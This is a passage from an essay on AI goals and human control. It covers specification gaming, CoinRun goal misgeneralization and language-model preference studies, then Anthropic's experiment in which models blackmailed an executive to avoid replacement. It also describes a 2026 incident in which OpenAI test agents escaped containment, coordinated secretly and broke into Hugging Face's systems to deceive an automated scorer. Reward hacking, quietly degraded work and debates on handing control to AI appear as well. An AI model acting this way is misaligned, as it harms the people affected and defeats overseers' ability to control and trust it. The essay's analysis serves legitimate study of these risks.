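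Instead of finishing the race, the program circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored 20% more on average than human players.

As in Wiener's bottle factory, the mistake was in the goal people had written down. OpenAI suggested having such programs learn from human demonstrations or from people's ratings of their attempts. Either would probably have kept this boat on course, since people can easily see when a boat isn't racing. But ratings are also a kind of score, and a program can exploit them if the raters can't tell good work from bad.

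### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case of a program learning the wrong goal. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The researchers then put it in random places and watched what the program did.

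The program still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The designers had written the reward correctly, but going right had earned exactly as much as getting the coin in every training level, so the program could not learn from the reward which one they meant. Unlike the boat, the program then scored poorly on its own reward.

Counting coins can hide the mistake, because the program sometimes runs into a coin on its way. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the program got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained program was better at staying alive.

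Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the program was aiming for the wall at the end by making the wall passable. In all 114 trials that reached the wall, the program went through it and kept going right. Yet the part of the program that estimated future reward gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. That part and the part that chose actions had learned different wrong goals, so "the program's goal" is partly a convenient description of how it behaved.

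In another of their games, the program earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Judging by its behaviour, it seemed to have adopted collecting keys as a goal in itself.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the program learn to go for the coin far more often. If a program that only runs right meets about 55% of these coins by accident, it misses the other 45% and loses the reward in about nine of every 1,000 training levels. That small loss was enough to change what training favoured. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that a program trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere.

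This supports the tool view, as long as engineers know what to vary. The CoinRun researchers knew because they had created the problem themselves, but nobody can list everything that happened to correlate with reward while a general-purpose language model was being trained.

### What language models prefer

A language model has no coin to run past, so researchers have tried asking it what it wants. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two at a time and made them choose. Then they looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*, and the model chooses *x* over *y* with probability

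*P* = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*)/√(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)),

where Φ converts a difference into a probability using the bell curve. If both spreads are 1 and the averages differ by 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time. If they differ by 3, it should do so about 98% of the time.

The scores fitted better for larger models. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, the inconsistency that Omohundro expected machines to remove from themselves. In the largest, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%. Some of the preferences were unpleasant, with models valuing their own existence above human well-being. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models "in a meaningful sense".

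Three studies from 2026 make this harder to accept. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that someone who prefers a new clinic to a new library should also prefer a better clinic to that library. They took 100 of the original statements, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed each comparison if it never became less likely to choose the statement as it improved.

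| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best, so coherence did not simply increase with size. The test is strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. The figures suggest that a model's ranking of a fixed list is less informative than it seemed about what the model would choose if the options changed slightly, though they don't mean that the models chose at random.

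*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests more directly whether a model has a single ranking. Suppose a model chooses tea over coffee 70% of the time and coffee over water 80% of the time. If it has one ranking, blurred by the same random noise for every drink, it should choose tea over water at least 80% of the time. A figure of 60% would break this rule, but a test for cycles would miss it because the model would still usually prefer tea to water. All the models in the study broke the rule significantly often, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. Mazeika's formula could accommodate some of these patterns because it lets the noise differ between outcomes, but the simplest explanation, that a model has one settled list of values, looks wrong.

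A model's preferences may be consistent and still not motivate it to act. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models chose consistently, with scores fitted to some of their choices predicting 94.4% of those held back. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for something it had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which reward had been promised.

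| What the researchers compared | How often the first beat the second |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", against "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize, against no stated prize | 40.5% |

A model that cared about its preferred outcomes should have written better when that would help bring them about, but none did so reliably. The models could write better, and the judges could tell, as the results of urging them to try hard show. The result for harmful prizes is harder to reconcile with the tool view, because the models wrote worse, without refusing, when winning would have paid for something harmful. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this aversion most likely came from people. But a user who read only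 the finished essay would not have known that the model was holding back.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models from several developers would resist being replaced, as Omohundro's argument predicts. In the best-known scenario, a model handling email for a fictional company read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Models from more than one developer threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

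Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) cite this experiment in *How to Count AIs* to support their claim that today's AIs already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users. They argue that this happens because pretraining, later training, prompts and stored memories all shape an AI's goals, and nobody fully controls the mixture. This explains how an AI could acquire a goal nobody gave it, but the blackmail is weaker evidence that the model had one, because a model can resist replacement to keep doing the job its instructions gave it.

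### The break-in of July 2026

A year after Anthropic's experiment with a fictional executive, OpenAI's models broke into a real company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to cut them off from the internet. The models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and wrote that without proper safeguards such agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

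The first accounts made the motive sound simple. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) described an agent that wanted the answer sheet. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. They had already found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got those answers, so they aimed to learn how it worked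 and deceive it.

The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

They did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The agents were also wrong about the scorer. It never checked how they got their answers, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

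Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had been told to use one particular weakness in each program and warned that any other approach would fail. If a task was impossible, an agent that followed its instructions could only stop, but these agents rarely gave up.

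The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, and a few refused to take part. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but no agent did. But Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to deceive people. Nearly all the deception they found was aimed at automatic systems.

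The way the agents treated each other is harder to explain as cheating on a test. Several risked or ended their own attempts in order to get information for the others. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents worked together on shared tasks. If so, the case resembles CoinRun, because helping another agent had always meant helping with the assigned task, and in July it no longer did.

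OpenAI had the right to stop the agents throughout, but it did not know it needed to. The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to them came on 19 July. OpenAI's usual monitoring of agents' reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had by August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. The problem may not be limited to OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the scope of a separate test that month, on networks built for the purpose.

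### How much the objections remove

Some critics call the scenario in the blackmail experiment contrived. The researchers supplied both the threat and the secret, and an office assistant would rarely find both in one inbox. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. It still shows that the models' safety training did not reliably stop them from attempting blackmail.

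The objection has less force for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because nobody scripted a scenario for them. The conditions were still unusual, since OpenAI had asked the models to attack software and had removed some of their safeguards. OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If the rate fell from one run in ten to one in 1,000, a company running a million such tasks a day would still have 1,000 cases a day.

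Another objection is that the models are playing a part. Ajayi and colleagues describe the view that a language model is a mixture of countless possible characters rather than one stable agent. A model that has read many stories about computers resisting shutdown might continue the story. This would weaken the claim that it has a lasting wish to survive, and the inconsistent preferences in the 2026 studies fit that reading fairly well. A threatening email does as much damage to the person who receives it if the model is playing a character. But the forecast changes, because a role-playing model's behaviour should depend more on the immediate situation than on any long-term plan.

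Critics also object to leading prompts. If the instructions tell a model to put a goal above everything else, the researchers have supplied the goal and perhaps hinted at the method. Zhou and Ackerman's results show how much a sentence of encouragement can change a model's work. So the blackmail should not count as proof that the model formed its own goal, but customers also write forceful instructions, and they would not expect blackmail to result. In July, by contrast, the prompt ruled out the approaches that the agents took.

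The broadest criticism is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), in which Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers often hoped for a particular result, relied on striking anecdotes and described what the animals did in human terms. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of Nim, a chimpanzee he had tried to teach sign language, he found that many of Nim's signs copied what the teacher had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to state clear hypotheses, use proper control conditions and be more careful with words such as "scheming".

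This criticism applies to parts of the July investigation. In the transcripts, agents often write about "sacrifice" and "the collective", which readers can easily take at face value. The investigators warn that the AI model they used often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add that a model's account of its reasoning may not be true. The agents' motives are therefore less certain than the break-in, which Hugging Face itself detected. The criticism barely applies to CoinRun, where the researchers compared the program with one that ignored the coin and tested a rival explanation.

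### Rewarding the score

Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

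A simple case shows how that could happen. Suppose an agent has an impossible task. It earns 1 if the grader passes its work, 0 if it admits defeat, and −1 if the grader catches it cheating. If the grader catches a fraction *d* of cheats and passes the rest, cheating earns

(1 − *d*) − *d* = 1 − 2*d*

on average. Training will therefore favour cheating unless the grader catches at least half of it. If admitting defeat earns 0.5, catching a quarter is enough. OpenAI is now making a change of this kind, by rewarding models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

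More capable models can find cheats that graders miss, which lowers *d*. OpenAI saw some of this in a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident. Attempts to find hidden files and probe the system became more common during training, which rewarded them. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward.

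This evidence supports Christiano's account of how models learn to cheat. It gives less support to his three-year forecast, which also requires models to cheat in the wider world and to keep control once they have it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, thinks models are getting close to doing this. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra expected agents to be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within another six months. A reader of the essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and found that communicating and hiding information helped.

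### New goals or unwanted means

Reed and colleagues draw the distinction this reader had in mind. They say an agent has "solution autonomy", a choice of means much like Yamada's weak autonomy, but only the human user has "goal autonomy". Most of the evidence since 2016 concerns the choice of means. The boat pursued the score it was given, Anthropic's models had a job to protect, and most of the agents in July were trying to pass a test OpenAI had set them.

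The claim that only people supply goals is too strong. Nobody told the CoinRun program to run right or the chest-opening program to hoard keys, so the own-goals view, taken literally, is correct about such cases. But the programs picked up those goals by accident in training and did not choose them. None of these experiments shows a system examining its final goal and replacing it with another, which Yamada's strong autonomy would require.

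The July agents fall somewhere in between. Perhaps they had the goal OpenAI intended, to do the task, and used forbidden means when they got stuck. Or perhaps training had given them the goal of passing the grader, whether or not they did the task. The tasks were impossible to complete honestly, so the results can't show which goal the agents had. A better test would use tasks that agents could pass either honestly or by cheating, with the same mark and the same effort, and count how often they cheated.

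The public may blame an AI about equally whether it chose its own goal or only the method. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about an AI that hacked bank accounts. On average, they rated its blame at 73.7 out of 100 when a person had told it to make money and it chose the method, and at 73.2 when it had chosen the goal as well.

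The distinction matters more to an engineer because the two cases need different fixes. If an agent has the right goal but uses bad means, it should switch to acceptable ones or stop and ask for help once those means are blocked. If it has learned to pursue the grade itself, it has a reason to look for another cheat each time a rule blocks one, so the engineer has to change what training rewards.

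## Who gives the orders when AI manages work and institutions (from the 2010s)

An AI can end up directing people because managers give it that job, even if it has no goal of its own and uses no forbidden method. Norbert Wiener warned about this in a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964). He called robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people chose to leave everything to the machine out of "laziness or cowardice". By the 2010s companies had a stronger motive, because software could assign work to thousands of people for much less than supervisors cost.

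### Drivers and warehouse workers

Researchers call the use of software to assign and evaluate people's work algorithmic management. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, interviewed drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. Each company's app sent a ride request to a driver, who had about 15 seconds to accept it. Drivers who turned down too many requests, or whose passengers rated them badly, could lose access to the app. Drivers often didn't know why they got a particular request, and had no supervisor to ask.

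Amazon used software similarly in its warehouses. Lecher (2019) reported in The Verge's *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* that the software measured each worker's speed and could generate warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. Amazon dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. The company said supervisors could override the software.

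In both cases software directs and people do the physical work, the reverse of what many people expect from automation. The tool view still holds, because Uber and Amazon chose their software's goals and could change them. But "human direction" can mean direction by a few people, and an executive's directive control is little comfort to a driver who loses his account at the weekend. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that a measure of humanity's overall influence does not show how people share that influence or which decisions anyone can contest.

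### Agents that hire people

Uber's software could direct only drivers who had signed up with Uber. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an AI agent can hire strangers. A user gives the agent a card number and a login for a freelancing site such as Upwork, and the agent fills in the forms, messages the workers and pays whoever does the job. Listings on RentAHuman, a site that exists for this purpose, have included taking a photograph, attending a meeting and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti. In February 2026 an agent advertised for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

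Krook treats the site as a prototype, and some of its users call it a scam. Still, it shows that an agent can have people do physical work for it without waiting for engineers to make robots more dexterous. It can also rely on people's senses, for example by asking a courier whether the food smells bad.

When a user instructs an AI agent and the agent instructs a worker, the user and the worker may each know only part of what is happening. A worker paid by an AI agent to photograph the back door of a shop can't tell whether the picture is for an estate agent or a burglar, and the user may not know that the AI agent asked for it. Krook argues that if a crime results, the law may struggle to hold anyone responsible, because the worker didn't know about the plan, the user didn't foresee the crime, and software can't have a guilty mind in law. He proposes making users and workers strictly liable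 for risks that are common knowledge.

Human workers can become suspicious and refuse a job, a protection that robots don't offer. An AI agent weakens this protection if it divides the job into pieces that each look innocent.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from the AI testing company Andon Labs filled the fridge at its request. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to below $800. The model sold metal cubes at a loss, let customers talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

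Anthropic's second phase, with newer models and better tools, went much better, though customers could still talk the shopkeeper into bad decisions. The earlier losses are therefore a poor guide to what models can do now. The trial is also weak evidence about losing control of AI, because Anthropic could have closed the shop at any moment and nobody depended on it for food.

### Directing an industrial boom

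Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides rapid industrial growth into three stages in its report *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025). First, AI improves technology and directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over the physical work and build more robots. In the last stage, very small machines build things at the scale of molecules.

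People come first in this sequence because there are already many of them and they have dexterous hands. An AI that knows how to wire a factory could talk a novice through the job by earpiece. However, tenfold growth is a bold forecast. Over five years, it would mean growing 58% a year, and even well-directed workers have to wait for cement to set and for officials to issue permits.

Workers keep some power in the first stage, because an AI that depends on human labor can't complete its plans if people stop working. Robots are currently too clumsy to replace them, which protects their bargaining position as well as their jobs. Workers would lose that power in the second stage, once robots could do the work.

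### Why institutions serve people

The idea that people have influence because others need their work is central to the argument for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence institutions through votes and purchases, but also because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People in these roles can threaten to withhold what they supply. This leverage is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

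Replacing people with AI directly reduces their leverage. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from people's work and spending. A strike that halves people's contribution costs the government 40 units. If AI companies later supply 90 of the 100 units, people supply only 10, and the same strike costs 5. The government also then has less to gain from keeping people healthy and educated.

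A ruler who wants to clear a square of protesters also needs soldiers who will obey, and in several revolutions soldiers have refused. Autonomous weapons would remove that obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and so depends less on its citizens' consent. Norway offers some hope, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and it stayed one. Institutions that people build beforehand can therefore outlast the need for their labour.

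Some incentives already work against people. A company that earns more when customers spend longer on their phones has a reason to make its products addictive, and a more capable AI would pursue that profit more effectively. A company with fewer staff and more money can also lobby for weaker labour laws, which would make it cheaper to replace the remaining staff.

Employers may have a sensible reason for each replacement, and those that hold back may lose business to those that don't, as Butler argued in *Erewhon*.

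*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, because people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams outperform unaided people but favour the AI's judgements, important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing some of it. The study analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe risks of this kind, such as a user letting the model make personal value judgements, in fewer than one in a thousand. But users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so a company that trains its models on user ratings may encourage such conversations. Deference is not necessarily harmful, as the study acknowledges, since a person can follow good medical advice without losing control of her life.

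The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks this picture leaves out people's capacity to fight back. His main complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, so society slides towards disaster with no real opposition. He expects conflict well before that point. People respond to what they believe is coming, just as depositors who think a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore change how AI develops before the AI that people fear exists.

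Some evidence supports this. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier that year in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. But much of the opposition concerns electricity bills, and a town that keeps out a data centre can still use AI running in the next state. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance works best while governments still need people's labour and taxes, which is also when the danger is hardest to see.

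Sienicki and Sienicki would call such a change permanent only if people lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. People might still be numerous and well off, so rising incomes would not show that they had kept control.

### People whose job is to control AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They draw on the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over manual tasks and people moved into operating and supervising the machines. They also expect companies to adopt AI over decades, because each has to reorganise its work around it. They argue that companies have good reason to keep AI under control, since AI that makes frequent mistakes is bad for business.

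An operator can keep control in this sense without watching every action, by setting limits beforehand, auditing a sample of results afterwards and installing automatic shut-offs.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. People moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, but it is unclear what they would move to if machines took over mental work too. Supervision is mental work, so an employer could also automate that. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, AI may not resemble earlier technologies.

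Both objections are fair, but they concern how long the arrangement can last. For the next few years, it reasonably describes many office jobs and gives people a way to keep effective control, provided that those whose job is to control AI can do it.

### Four hundred approvals a day

Suppose a manager has to approve 400 AI decisions, such as insurance payments, in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each if she never takes a break. Suppose also that eight of the 400 are wrong, that a hurried look catches 30% of wrong decisions, and that a careful check of six minutes or more catches 90%.

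| What the manager does | Time for each decision she looks at | Average catch, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at all 400 | 72 seconds | 2.4 |
| Checks 80 at random and passes the rest | 6 minutes | 1.4 |
| Checks 40 that the AI marks as doubtful, including 6 of the wrong ones | 12 minutes | 5.4 |
| Shares the 400 equally with four colleagues | 6 minutes | 7.2 |

The manager has formal authority over all 400 decisions in every row. Sharing the work gives people the most control, but the firm has to pay five salaries. Letting the AI mark the doubtful cases is much cheaper, and many firms would choose it. But the AI then chooses which of its decisions the manager reviews, so she never sees the cases where it is confident and wrong.

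Paperwork can make her position worse. If approving takes one click but each rejection takes ten minutes to justify, ten rejections use up 100 minutes and leave 58 seconds for each of the other 390 cases. A tired manager then has an incentive to approve cases so that she can go home on time.

Some real reviewers have had far less than the manager's 72 seconds. In ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months. Software picked out the claims and the doctors signed the rejections in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the article's account of its process.

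Extra time helps only if reviewers use their own judgement, and experiments on over-reliance suggest that they often don't. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group coped better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

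That result makes it more important to train future experts. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses "capability debt" for what happens when an organisation keeps up its output by weakening the skills, review capacity and apprenticeships it needs for reliable work. A hospital that lets AI read all the easy scans saves money this year, but in 15 years it may have few radiologists with enough practice to overrule the AI on a hard scan.

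People can also trust machines too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when it forecast better than they did. So blind trust isn't a fixed human trait, and an employer can reduce it. The insurer in the example could plant a few known errors among the 400 decisions each day and tell the manager afterwards which ones she missed. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of fake weapons.

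### What the law requires

Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who are supposed to make the final decision will eventually "just rubber-stamp" what the AI recommends. They say regulated firms are responsible for preventing this through training and procedures. The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, requiring developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, reject its output and stop it. The firm using the system must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do this.

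The high-risk class includes software that screens job applicants, dismisses workers or allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour, so it covers much of algorithmic management. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force days earlier postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

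The EU's 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close the account of someone who works through an app, such as a driver or courier. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. European courts have also considered whether the human has a real role in such decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, applying data protection law, ruled against Uber in a case about drivers' accounts, finding that the people involved in the dismissals had played little more than a symbolic part.

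The court's question is the right one to ask about the manager who has 72 seconds to review each of 400 decisions. The AI Act sets no minimum review time, so whether 72 seconds counts as effective oversight will depend on the task, and probably on how a future court rules.

Reed and colleagues doubt that checking an AI agent's decisions afterwards can manage the risk when the agent carries them out itself. They also point out that holding people accountable makes sense only if they have both knowledge and control. The knowledge is split between the company that trained the model, which knows its weaknesses, and a bank that uses it, which knows how it is used. A law that made the bank's manager answer for everything would blame her for harm she had no means to prevent.

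Legislators in some American states have focused on who may hold company office. Ohio's House Bill 469, which a Republican representative introduced in September 2025, would bar AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. It would also declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. The bill went to the House technology committee and will lapse if it has not passed when the two-year session ends on 31 December 2026. Utah enacted a narrower law in 2024 that denies AI legal personhood but does not address company office.

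A ban on AI directors would change less than expected. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, already requires every director to be a natural person. A ban also would not stop a human chief executive from asking a model what to do each morning and doing it. The human would have formal authority, and shareholders would have someone to sue, which is useful. But effective human control of the company would depend on how often the chief executive rejected the model's advice.

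### Whether people should accept AI rule

These laws assume that people want to remain in charge. Some people close to AI development think humans won't stay in charge, and a few think they shouldn't. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes one of them, who worked at a large AI laboratory. He thought the only possible outcome for humanity after superintelligence was permanent rule by an AI, hopefully a benevolent one. He didn't prefer this, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Critics call the belief that people should entrust their future to AI "handoverism".

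The most practical argument for handing control to AI is that it would get better results. According to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, proponents point to self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

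This is a good argument for delegating tasks. But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. Much of politics is choosing between aims people disagree about, such as lower taxes and shorter hospital queues, and no safety record can show which choice is right.

As Teslo reads him, the blogger Scott Alexander goes further and would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned with their interests. They could then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish that the AI was benevolent.

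Some invented numbers show why her question matters. Suppose one in ten candidate AIs is malign, and a test passes every benevolent one and 20% of the malign ones. An AI that passes still has about a 2% chance of being malign. That might be acceptable for a hospital scheduler, which the hospital could replace, but with a ruler that nobody can remove, it is a 2% chance of losing everything. If the malign AIs are clever enough to pass every time, the chance stays at 10%.

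A newsletter from Forethought separates whether to hand over control to AI from what kind of AI should receive it. Its author worries about AIs that would make the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century permanent, and would prefer ones that reflect carefully on ethics and act on their conclusions. This preference will appeal to anyone who is glad that people in 1700 could not make their own moral beliefs permanent. But such an AI could also reach conclusions that people find abhorrent, and people could not reject those conclusions after a handover.

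A smaller group would welcome AI as humanity's successor. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises the view of Dan Faggella, who argues that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe something similar. He still expects machines to surpass people at everything that matters, but he denies that superiority would give them a right to take over, and asks by what standard anyone has judged humanity unworthy. His economic argument, that no investor would fund a replacement for humanity, is weaker because gradual disempowerment could happen without such an investor. Shapiro raises that possibility but says only that it does not convince him.

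Teslo also objects that a handover would bind billions of people without their consent, and she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards. This objection applies even if the AI turned out to be wise and kind, because people would still have no say in who governs them.

In public, the heads of the leading AI companies agree with the critics. Castro reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Mills quoted Meta's Alexandr Wang as saying that people should not be "okay" with one. Mills also reported, partly from unnamed sources, that many people at Anthropic expect humanity to cede some authority to superintelligent systems, and often think it should. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn over "life-critical" decisions to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in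 charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams did not believe the denial (*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, 2026), while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it consistent with everything Amodei had said in public.

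Amodei's defence depends on distinguishing an AI that governs society from one that completes a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug. The distinction is less clear when the tasks are parts of government. An AI that handled every benefit claim, tax audit and parole report from beginning to end would do much of the governing, even under elected ministers. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that something similar could happen without anyone choosing it. He says that within five, ten or twenty years, people may no longer understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening.

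Rejecting handover is also easier than explaining how to avoid it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Being Against Handoverism* that AI companies know handover is unpopular but have no better plan for superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative is either worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI at all. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has offered one of the more definite proposals. He wants to use AI to monitor other AI, so that people stay in control and trustworthy systems keep ahead of dangerous ones. According to Mowshowitz, Barak accepts that this will fail at the current pace of progress and would need a cap on that pace, but he does not know a good way to set one.
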